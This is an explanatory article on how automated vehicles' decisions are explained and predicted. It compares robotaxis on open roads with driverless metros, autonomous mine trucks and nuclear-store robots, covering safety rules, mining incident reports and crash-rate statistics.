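# Explainability, predictability and trust in autonomous vehicles on open roads

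## What an automated vehicle decides and who needs it explained

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for at least part of a journey, using sensors and software to watch the road, steer and brake. The best-known kind on public streets is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Driverless vehicles also run on metro lines and in mines, but there a single operator controls who comes near them. A robotaxi meets pedestrians, cyclists and drivers whom its operator has never trained, and they have to guess what it will do next. When they guess wrong, somebody will want to know why the vehicle acted as it did. A good explanation depends on how the software is designed and who is asking.

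*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis under stated conditions. The driving task covers steering, speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people, but not choosing the destination. The inclusion of signalling matters for everyone outside the vehicle.

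### From sensors to steering

Suppose a robotaxi is coming up behind a cyclist on a street where a delivery van has parked. Its sensors record the scene many times a second. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each type of sensor does on the company's robotaxis. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to capture the scene in three dimensions. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in rain, fog or dust that would obscure a camera's view. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez's *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026).

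Perception software turns these readings into objects, here a cyclist and a van, each with a position and a speed. It also works out where the robotaxi is, often using a stored map. Errors at this stage can affect some people more than others. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 84 publications, cites work by Li and colleagues that found a bias towards missing pedestrians who are children or have darker skin.

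Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next several seconds, including whether the cyclist will swing out around the van. Planning software chooses the route across town, the manoeuvre to make now (wait behind the cyclist, or pass), and the exact path and speed that carry out the manoeuvre without a collision. Control software converts that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

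Each stage passes the next a summary that omits some information. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically outputs a box and a label and discards the rest of the scene. The planner receives "pedestrian" and a position, but perhaps nothing about the phone she is looking at. Errors also pass from one stage to the next. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a crash. The reason a vehicle braked may therefore be an error made two stages before the brakes were applied.

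### Separate modules or one network

For more than two decades, most developers built these stages as separate modules with carefully specified connections between them. This design makes the vehicle's decisions easier to explain, because engineers can read what the perception module passed to the prediction module and find the stage at fault. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, its weakness is that engineers cannot write a rule for every unusual situation, because an effectively unlimited number of them can arise on streets.

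An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration commands, and training adjusts all the numbers together to improve the final driving. An early example, which Kapse describes, is ALVINN, a 1989 network that took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a smaller laser image, passed them through 29 intermediate units and produced a steering direction. Designs since then have changed mostly in scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who take a favourable view of the results, write that in 2024 version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network trained on data from customers' cars.

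Developers commonly train such a network first to copy competent human drivers, then reward it, in simulation and on difficult cases from the fleet, for outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother driving. The two phases probably have opposite effects on predictability. Copying people gives the vehicle human habits of lane position, merging and yielding, which other drivers can anticipate even though nobody can tell from the network why it acts as it does. Reward-based training doesn't inherently favor human-like driving, so it could make a vehicle safer in rare situations but also less like what the driver behind expects. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that imitation makes driving feel natural. The possible loss of familiarity is an inference from their description, and they measure neither effect.

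In practice, the contrast is less clean than the two labels suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term because many systems with that label keep considerable internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, describes a large model that is trained end to end but also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form other software can check. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says this disclosure narrows the gap between the two companies. Waymo distinguishes its system more sharply from pure end-to-end networks, warning that people can hardly understand how such networks reach decisions. It also adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

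These descriptions come from the company itself. The checking layer, which is itself partly AI, can establish that a path broke no limit, but not why the network preferred it to another path that would also have passed. A readable list of objects also does not prove that the vehicle braked because of one of them. Waymo also uses a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, to supply hints in strange scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The company considers such models too slow for direct control. Related models can write out reasons for a manoeuvre, but those reasons may not be true.

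### Levels, operating limits and help from outside

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels: no automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises throughout. At Level 3, the human may attend to other things but must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system handles its own failures within stated conditions, and at Level 5 those conditions no longer apply. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). A robotaxi with no driver is Level 4.

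An automation level describes the roles that designers intend for the human and the machine, not how well either performs. Tesla's supervised product, for example, can steer, brake and change lanes for an entire city trip, but it is a Level 2 system because the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to intervene.

The level also doesn't specify what kind of place the vehicle drives in. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from an industry association, gives a military base and a mapped-off city centre as examples of the same Level 4. The places, roads, weather, speeds and times in which a system is designed to drive are called its operational design domain (ODD). Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise when it is about to leave it, using conditions such as rain, fog, light, lane markings and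 the type of road. A manufacturer can therefore exclude snow or motorways, but it has much less power to exclude a kind of human behaviour, because even on a dry, well-lit street inside the mapped area, somebody may step off the kerb without looking.

When a vehicle cannot continue, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a British standards vocabulary entry, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the ODD among the reasons. The European Commission asks that the vehicle slow at no more than about 4 metres per second squared, warn other road users, and stop in the safest possible place, with harder braking allowed after a severe failure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft United Nations guidance, lists stopping in lane, on the shoulder or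 in a nearby parking spot among the possible end states. A car stopped in a traffic lane can therefore meet the definition and still be a hazard to approaching traffic.

A person elsewhere may help the vehicle get moving again. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that SAE's 2021 revision defined remote assistance and remote driving separately. A remote assistant responds to requests from the vehicle or suggests a path, while the ADS continues driving. The EU equivalent, the remote intervention operator, may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes at a standstill, change the route or order a stop, but may not drive. Remote helpers see only what the vehicle transmits, so they need the situation explained as much as people on the street do.

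### Open and closed as a scale

SAE defines "on-road" by access, so parking areas and private campuses count if the public may enter. A site can be classified more exactly by who may enter, who fixes the layout, who sets the rules, and who has been trained to deal with the vehicles. On a driverless metro line or in a mine, the operator controls all four.

A city street is near the other end. Anyone may enter it, utand building crews change its layout, and legislators and police set rules that local habit modifies in practice. Human drivers hold licences, but few have been taught about robotaxis, and pedestrians include six-year-olds with no training at all.

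Automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a space, falls between the two. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps its speed at 30 km/h and confines it to a restricted ODD. The operating manual must assign every safety role and include a process for assessing planned changes to the site. The car park's layout is therefore almost as controlled as a closed site's, but other drivers and pedestrians use the same floor. The Commission's tests accordingly include another car claiming the right of way, and objects placed behind curves and on ramps that are as small as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. A site can be closed in some respects and open in others, and wherever it is open, the operator has to guess how people will behave while they guess what the vehicle will do.

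### Safe, predictable, explained and trusted

Safety concerns the risk of harm, which the 2022 EU rules treat as unreasonable when it exceeds the risk from a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. Predictability concerns how well a particular person can foresee the vehicle's next move, so the same vehicle can be predictable to a resident who passes it daily and baffling to a visitor.

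Predictability, safety and explainability do not guarantee one another. A shuttle that never slows for a blind crossing is dangerous, even though anyone who has watched it for a week can say exactly what it will do. A robotaxi can be safe, with an excellent crash record, yet slow at one junction for reasons its own engineers cannot find. A vehicle might also leave a complete and accurate record of why it swerved, although nobody could have foreseen the swerve.

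An explanation is an account of why the vehicle acted, given to a particular audience, and accounts differ in what they establish. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a decision justifiable if one can show that it was good, without necessarily showing how the software computed it. They call a system traceable if an outside auditor can follow the causal chain from input to output. They call a system explainable if it only attaches an explanation to its output, and they warn that this explanation may not reflect what produced the output. An explanation is faithful if it does reflect what produced the output. If a pedestrian was at the kerb but the software was reacting to a reflection in a shop window, "I stopped for a pedestrian" may justify the stop, but it is not a faithful explanation.

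Trust is an attitude that people hold, while trustworthiness is a property of the system and the organisation behind it. The American Automobile Association survey that Kuznietsov and colleagues cite, in which 68% of US drivers were wary of automated vehicles, measures trust but not whether the vehicles deserved it. The useful goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in a given situation. Explanations can support calibrated trust, but a fluent account of a bad decision undermines it. Kuznietsov and colleagues also hold that explainability alone does not make a system trustworthy, since robustness, privacy, fairness and human oversight matter too.

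### One hard stop, five people

In this invented example, a robotaxi with one passenger is travelling at 50 km/h along a street that looks empty when it brakes hard, stops and waits. The timings below are rough judgements, but the EU rules indicate what information such a vehicle would have to supply.

The driver behind the robotaxi needs to know first that it is braking, and has the least time to react. At 50 km/h, both cars cover about 14 metres each second. If the second car follows one second behind, its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars brake equally hard, the second car needs about 7 metres more than it has and hits the robotaxi. No message explaining the stop could arrive early enough to help. This driver needs brake lights and, better still, a predictable vehicle that does not brake hard where human drivers would carry on. An explanation is useful only afterwards, to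 an insurer or a court.

Within a few seconds, the passenger wants to know whether there is danger, whether the car is still working and whether to stay inside. A short, true statement would be enough, such as "The car has stopped for a possible obstacle and is checking the road." The Commission requires that occupants have adequate information where safe operation calls for it, a way to ask the vehicle to stop and, where the safety concept includes a remote operator, an audiovisual link to that operator. These duties concern safety, and it is less clear whether they include explaining what caused a fright once it has passed.

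The remote assistant may have half a minute before a queue forms. The assistant needs current views of the cabin and the street, which the EU rules require, and a plain indication of what the vehicle has detected, where, and what it proposes to do. Tracing the cause through the software would not help at this point. If the vehicle reports an object that no camera shows, the assistant has to judge whether the detection is false or the cameras have missed something. Dismissing a real detection could send the car into a person.

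An engineer can wait hours or days for an explanation, but it has to reflect what actually caused the vehicle's behavior. Perception may have reported an object that was not there, or it may have correctly detected a man standing between parked cars while the prediction that he would step out was wrong. The planner may have kept too wide a margin, or the brakes may have responded too strongly to a mild command. Each fault needs a different repair. If the system has separate modules, the engineer can inspect what each one passes to the next. A single network may have no such intermediate outputs, so the engineer may have to rerun the scene with details altered to see which ones change the outcome.

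An investigator may arrive weeks later, perhaps after a collision, and cannot rely on the company's word. The 2022 EU rules require the vehicle to record listed occurrences with the date, time, position, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason, and to protect those records against tampering. The list includes collisions, requests to a remote operator and the start of an emergency operation, but not hard braking in itself. If our robotaxi had driven off again after two seconds without treating the stop as an emergency, the rules might not have required any record of it. Recorded times must be accurate to within one second, during which the robotaxi would travel 14 metres at this speed. Images would help to establish what was in the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal to amend draft United Nations rules so that recorded images run from seven seconds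 before an event to seven seconds after it.

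## How closed sites make driverless vehicles predictable

If a driverless metro train had made the hard stop in the last example, most of the five people would have had few questions. The vehicle behind would be another train, whose computer receives a limit by radio on how far it may go. Nobody would normally be near the track. Staff in the control room would have a short list of likely causes, such as a train ahead, a door fault or a lost radio link, and could tell the passengers which one it was without studying a neural network. The operator keeps the situation this simple by controlling the surroundings, which removes much of the need for explanation that exists on a street.

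### Driverless metros

Railways grade automation by how much of the work staff on the train still do. At the highest grade, GoA4, trains run unattended, as International Railway Journal explains. At the end of 2023, 60 urban areas had at least one such line, with a combined length of 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). The first line opened in 1981, but the total length more than doubled in the five years after December 2018, when UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), a study by RATP Dev, a French operator of such lines, puts the total above 2,300 km.

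UITP counts a railway as a metro only if it has an exclusive right-of-way, meaning track that no other traffic shares. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people off the track between stations, but at platforms the public stands within a step of moving trains. Many driverless lines therefore use platform screen doors, which form a wall along the platform edge and open only when a train has stopped behind them. RATP Dev credits these doors and continuous speed control with making automated lines safer. Its study of automated lines draws on more than 30 interviews with people in the industry, so it is better evidence of how they think the system works than of how much safer it is.

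Signalling on modern lines is usually communications-based train control. Each train works out its position along the track and keeps reporting it by radio. A trackside computer calculates the furthest point each train may safely reach, which is short of the rear of the train ahead, and sends that limit back. The onboard computer then works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop before the limit, and brakes the train if it goes faster. If the radio link fails, the train receives no new limit and stops.

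A driverless vehicle that runs on rails at a closed site doesn't have to predict what people will do. The rails steer it, so the system only has to decide the speed. It doesn't need to tell a pedestrian from a shadow, because the operator keeps pedestrians out.

### The distance between two trains

How far apart must two trains be? Suppose the one behind is travelling at speed *v* when it has to stop. For *t* seconds the message travels, the computer responds and the brakes build up, and in the worst case the train carries on at full speed throughout, covering *v·t*. It then slows at a steady rate *b*. Losing speed *v* at that rate takes *v/b* seconds, and the average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*/2 × *v/b*, or *v*²/(2*b*). With a margin for errors in the measured positions, the separation is:

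separation = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*b*) + margin

With an illustrative speed of 22 metres per second (about 79 km/h), a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the train covers 44 m before the brakes take hold and 242 m while braking. The total of 286 m, before the margin is added, is about a fifth of the 1,376 m that UITP gives as the average distance between metro stops. The calculation is cautious because it is based on the train ahead stopping instantly, whereas a real train would need some distance to stop.

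The railway knows or controls every term in the calculation. It sets the speed, and the onboard computer enforces it. Engineers can measure the reaction time because it depends on equipment rather than on a driver who may be tired. They can test the brakes and then assume a braking rate low enough for a full train to achieve on wet rails. They set the margin from the known error in the position measurements. If the braking rate fell to 0.8 m/s², the train would need about 60 m more, but the control room could compensate by ordering every train on the line to slow down. At half the speed and the original braking rate, the separation is only 82.5 m before the margin is added. No other vehicle can pull into the gap, as one can on a street.

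When a train brakes because it has come too close to its limit, the formula and the logged values explain why. This explanation is faithful because the computer used the same formula and values to apply the brakes, so an engineer who repeats the calculation is checking the actual cause.

Passengers still need to hear from someone when service breaks down. RATP Dev argues that trust in a driverless line depends on how the operator handles disruptions, which takes credible information and visible staff as well as a technical fix. Veronica Vanterpool of the engineering firm AECOM told RATP Dev's researchers that some people in the United States feel insecure on trains with no staff present. Those passengers want to know that someone is in charge and what will happen next, which is much easier to provide than an explanation of a neural network's decisions.

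### Autonomous haul trucks

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. Komatsu launched the first commercial driverless system for them in 2008. The 1,000th truck it commissioned with its system, at a gold mine in Nevada, carries 290 tonnes (Komatsu, 2026). Caterpillar had 690 autonomous trucks working at the end of 2024, up from 100 in 2017, and hopes to triple the number by 2030, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). Both companies supplied their own figures, and Komatsu's total may include trucks that have since retired. The trade outlet Mining Technology reported 3,832 autonomous trucks worldwide in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier. China had 2,090 by August, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData, cited by the Australian trade association HVIA.

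A mine is harder to close off than a metro. It has no rails, and its roads move as the digging proceeds. People have to go in to survey, water the roads and make repairs. According to Australia's Mining Monthly, no manufacturer has successfully automated the loading, so each excavator has an operator in its cab. The mine therefore relies more on procedures and electronics than on walls.

ISO 17757 is the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Its first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), defines an autonomous operating zone as a designated area in which machines may drive themselves. A barrier or an electronic system controls which people and vehicles may enter or leave. Staff who supervise the machines remotely must be able to stop every machine under their control, and none may move again until an operator acts. Each machine must show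 which mode it is in, including an "approach mode" in which it will not move unless somebody on board intervenes. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining. Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety* (2019) has since replaced this edition.

Inside the zone, one control system directs the traffic. A control-room operator gives a truck its destination, and the software assigns it a path along roads that staff have entered on a digital map. According to HVIA, field staff check that the survey lines guiding the trucks are correct. The system also tracks staffed vehicles, and a screen in the cab can show the driver a nearby truck's planned path. Few drivers on city streets have a similar display for nearby robotaxis.

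The trucks do have their own sensors. ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar Minestar Command Enables Autonomous Hauling* describes trucks that keep their distance from one another and slow or stop when they detect an obstacle or anticipate meeting another vehicle. According to ISO, a machine may detect an object late or not at all, put it in the wrong place, mistake it for something else or react to an object that does not exist. Robotaxis can make the same errors, but a mine can keep most of the difficult objects away from the sensors.

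Western Australia wrote much of this into official guidance early on. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice drawn up with mine operators and manufacturers, advises separating autonomous machines from staffed ones where possible and restricting certain functions to authorised people. It also recommends awareness training for everybody on the site, including those who never work with the trucks, and a formal process for any change. *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a newer WorkSafe WA publication, covers the traffic plan for a whole mine and the design and upkeep of its haul roads.

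A mining company can train people on this scale because it knows who will be on site. By late 2023, over 2,000 people in the Queensland coal division of the mining company BHP had taken courses in automation and data-driven work, HVIA reports. A mine can also stop all operations in adverse weather, as the Western Australian code suggests. A robotaxi company can take its own cars off the road in a storm, but it can't remove other road users.

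Automated container ports and warehouses also keep people and driverless vehicles apart. At an automated terminal, driverless carriers typically move containers within a fenced yard, while lorry drivers deliver and collect at its edge. In many robotic warehouses, wheeled robots bring shelves to workers who stand outside the robots' area. Before anyone enters that area, they make the nearby robots slow down or stop.

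### When the closure fails

This predictability depends on people keeping the map, the radio network and the access rules in order. At one Western Australian mine, nobody had signposted or marked out an intersection that existed in the control system. During a night shift, a control-room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right there and loop round to a position beneath an excavator's bucket. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the truck was about to turn and, on realising, tried to get out of the way. The truck detected the cart but was moving at about 40 km/h and could not avoid the collision. The driver suffered minor injuries.

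*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state safety regulator WorkSafe WA, attributes the collision to the crossing paths, the unmarked intersection, and the truck's speed and response time. It also finds that the mine's procedures for changing roads in the control system were inadequate. The water cart had a display for monitoring the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of that path when the vehicles collided.

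The truck made the turn the control room had set. Anyone looking at the control system could have predicted it, but it surprised the driver, who most needed to foresee it. A better explanation afterwards of why the truck turned would not have helped the driver, though a sign at the intersection might have.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in which workers needed to know why two autonomous trucks had stopped but had the wrong explanation. The trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Staff believed that the trucks had lost contact and could not start again by themselves, so they sent two operators to climb aboard and drive them away. In fact the trucks were still in contact, and the system was holding them back behind a protective "bubble" because other vehicles nearby had lost contact.

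Meanwhile, staff had given instructions to deactivate vehicles in the area. When the last vehicle without contact went off the system, the bubble disappeared, and both trucks resumed following their previous commands just as the operators were about to board. Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other moved aside as the second truck went past.

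The trucks had lights showing their mode, but the operators did not observe them. WorkSafe WA also found that staff were unclear about how the trucks behaved in each mode, that they could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and that the trucks had not detected a person about to board. Previous communication faults may also have made the operators less wary. From outside, a truck that has lost contact looks much like one waiting for an obstruction to clear, but only the waiting truck will drive off once it does. The operators therefore needed to know why a truck had stopped to predict whether it would move. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field.

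Other accidents had less to do with how well people understood the truck. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, two autonomous trucks collided on a wet haul road, one loaded and travelling at 27 km/h, the other empty and travelling at 14 km/h. The company said heavy rain had made the road slick and one truck had slid into the other, Mining Technology reported. In the train formula, this means the braking rate had dropped below what the road normally allowed. The outlet also noted that the state's code contained nothing specific on heavy rain beyond a general line about suspending work. The regulator said operators must verify local conditions, according to Fully Loaded. Someone still has to inspect the roads at a mine, though this is easier than it would be for a robotaxi company to inspect a city.

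In New South Wales, a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator inside a zone with a collision-avoidance system. The excavator was not fitted with that system, according to the NSW Resources Regulator, which was still investigating when it reported this. At the Goonyella mine in Queensland, an autonomous truck and an excavator collided. The chief inspector told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after a communications outage.

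These cases show several ways a closed site can become partly open even though its boundary hasn't changed. Without data on hours driven, we can't tell how often this happens or whether autonomous mines have more or fewer accidents than conventional ones.

### Why nuclear workers and inspectors still want reasons

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) argue for robots that explain themselves in nuclear waste stores, although these are about as closed as a site can be. The people who direct such a robot have to rely on its decisions, and the regulator has to be satisfied that it will obey the safety rules. Neither group is likely to accept a new machine just because the site is closed. Members of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation had already co-written a set of principles under which autonomous components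 should be as transparent and verifiable as possible.

One example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of steel drums and measures radiation at several waypoints. It must keep a set distance from the drums and avoid areas of high radiation if it can. On its way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. When the operator asks why it went to C and not B, the rover replies that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the route and that it is not supposed to hit obstacles. It could also show a picture for the operator to check.

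An inspector might also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The software then tries out the instruction without moving the rover, finds the rule that blocks it, and reports that X is closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go. This lets the inspector test a safety rule before anything has gone wrong. A similar question would have been useful at the Western Australian mine, where the answer to "Why can't you move?" could have been that the trucks were waiting for other vehicles and would set off once those had gone.

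To make such answers possible, Luckcuck and colleagues propose using a program based on explicit logic to make the high-level decisions. The program stores "beliefs", which are statements about its surroundings such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and uses them to choose among plans that people have already written. Neural networks do narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. All the information passes through the part of the system that makes and explains decisions, so each explanation can draw on the beliefs and rules that produced the decision. Engineers can also check mathematically whether the program has a given property, for example that it will eventually record the belief that it has reached its goal.

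An explanation of this kind should accurately reflect how the rover chose its plan, but it can still be wrong about the world. If the image network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the explanation would report an obstacle that wasn't there, and the logic could not explain the mistake. The picture would then help more than the words. In 2022 the design was only a proposal and had not yet been implemented. The researchers cite two studies on which explanations people prefer, but these had just 30 and 38 participants.

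They also advise against saying too much, since a detailed answer in an emergency could use up the time needed to prevent harm. In the waste store, a short answer will often be enough because the waypoints are mapped, the drums stay where workers put them, and there is a written limit on how close the rover may go.

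## Why open roads make behaviour harder to predict

Nobody can inventory a city street the way workers can inventory a nuclear waste store. Unusual situations keep arising, and conditions drift from those the software was trained in. Other people also change their behaviour in response to the vehicle, and most of them have had no training and never agreed to take part.

### Situations that never run out

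A few types of street event are common, and a very large number are rare. There are so many rare types that a fleet often meets one of them. If there are a thousand rare types and the fleet meets each one once in 10 million miles, it meets one of them about every 10,000 miles.

Engineers can estimate how much they have yet to see without listing it. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters and staff have sorted them into types. Some types, such as a fallen branch, appear dozens of times, but 300 of the encounters are of a type that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is:

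chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all encounters = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

If an encounter chosen at random from the log had happened last, it would have been new at that moment only if no other logged encounter shared its type. This is true of 300 of the 10,000 encounters. So if a fleet logs 100 unusual encounters a day, about three of them should be of a type it has not logged before.

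More driving lowers the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type, but slowly when there are many rare types. If doubling the log to 20,000 encounters left 480 types seen only once, the chance would still be 2.4%. It also depends on how finely staff sort the log, since counting a cyclist with a ladder and a cyclist with a surfboard as separate types produces more types seen only once. A new type isn't necessarily dangerous, because good software would give both cyclists extra room.

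### Conditions that drift away from the training data

The estimate holds only if future encounters come from the same mix as those in the log, and on open roads that mix changes. Kuznietsov and colleagues list weather, worn components and the behaviour of other drivers among the variations driving software must handle. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for cases where the software meets conditions that differ, in kind or in proportion, from those in its training data.

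Training corrects a neural network only on the examples in the data. These corrections largely determine what the network does in situations with many examples. In situations with few or none, the network still produces a steering and speed command, but training has done little or nothing to make that command a good one. For example, if the data includes few icy junctions, an engineer who has watched the network handle ten thousand dry ones has a poor basis for predicting what it will do at an icy one.

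A change in how often situations occur can cause trouble even when none of the situations is new. Suppose the software makes a noticeable mistake once in 1,000 miles of heavy rain and once in 100,000 miles otherwise. In a city where 1% of the miles are in heavy rain, it makes about 2 mistakes per 100,000 miles. In a city where 5% are, the same software makes about 6.

The vehicle's behaviour can change too. A company may update the software on its whole fleet overnight. The cars may then behave differently at a corner where a resident has spent months learning to predict them, and she may not know that she has to learn again.

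### People who react to the vehicle

A pedestrian decides whether to step into the road partly by guessing what the vehicle will do, while the vehicle's prediction software is estimating what the pedestrian will do. This makes pedestrians harder to predict than objects whose movement doesn't depend on the vehicle. Pedestrians and human drivers often resolve the uncertainty with a glance or a wave, but a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to exchange these signals.

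Over time these guesses become habits. If robotaxis reliably stop for anybody who steps off the kerb, people who have noticed will probably step off more readily than they would in front of a human driver, who might be looking at a phone. The robotaxi may then become worse at predicting people, because this behaviour was rare in its training data, which came from streets where people were wary of human drivers. Kuznietsov and colleagues also mention road users who may deliberately exploit automated vehicles.

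It is hard to test how other road users will react to new driving software. Developers can replay recorded traffic in a simulator with the new software driving the car, but the recorded road users don't respond to it. If the new software brakes where the old software did not, the car behind keeps moving as it did in the recording. Developers can also simulate road users who react, but this helps only to the extent that the reactions are modelled correctly.

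Robotaxis also have to deal with one another. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes two minor sideswipes in 2023, each between two cars from the robotaxi company Cruise. Evidently, even cars from the same fleet could not always pass each other without touching.

### Bystanders who never agreed to take part

Unlike passengers, who install an app, accept the company's terms and could take a bus instead, pedestrians don't choose to deal with a robotaxi. The company can't train the people around its cars the way a mine trains its workers, so it can't make sure they know what a light on the roof means or forbid them to walk close behind.

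Bystanders predict what an autonomous vehicle will do from experience of human drivers, from a video, or from another company's robotaxi that drives differently. One person may see a slow approach to a crossing as an invitation to cross, and another may see the same approach as a malfunction. The company can't correct either interpretation, and it doesn't know which person its car is about to meet.

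Consent also matters for a reason that has little to do with prediction. Kuznietsov and colleagues observe that users of an inscrutable vehicle could never contest decisions that affect their bodily integrity. Unlike passengers, people on the pavement bear part of the risk without having chosen it, which gives them a stronger claim to know why the vehicle acted, even if knowing would not help them predict what it will do. Nobody consents to human drivers either, but human drivers have passed a test, and a court can ask them to explain their actions.

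### What a clean record can prove

If nobody can list every situation, a company might instead drive so far without killing anyone that the list stops mattering. Suppose each mile carries the same small chance *p* of a death. The chance of *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

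e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the same reasoning to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that figure, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

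If one death occurs during testing, the upper bound becomes roughly 4.7/*n*, so the same claim requires about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Companies have since put cars into service and counted crashes during operation, and mileages that looked impossible in 2016 are now achievable.

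The calculation treats all miles as equally risky, although software and conditions change. Its benchmark is also crude, because the 2013 rate covers the whole country and includes motorcycles, lorries and freeways. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would change the requirement to between 214 and 272 million miles. A rate for the streets a fleet uses would be an even better benchmark.

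### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

The newest comparison, by Waymo itself, covers 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
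| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did, and 86% fewer involving cyclists. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the count of human injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The company has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and posts the data so that others can repeat the calculations.

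The result depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's focus on dense districts, where people crash more often.

Teoh and colleagues still found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. They studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Because companies must report scrapes that a private driver would ignore, the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met or possibly met that standard. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% below. Its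 overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and almost the same as the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is more independent than Waymo's page, but it relies on Waymo's mileage data, and the page quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

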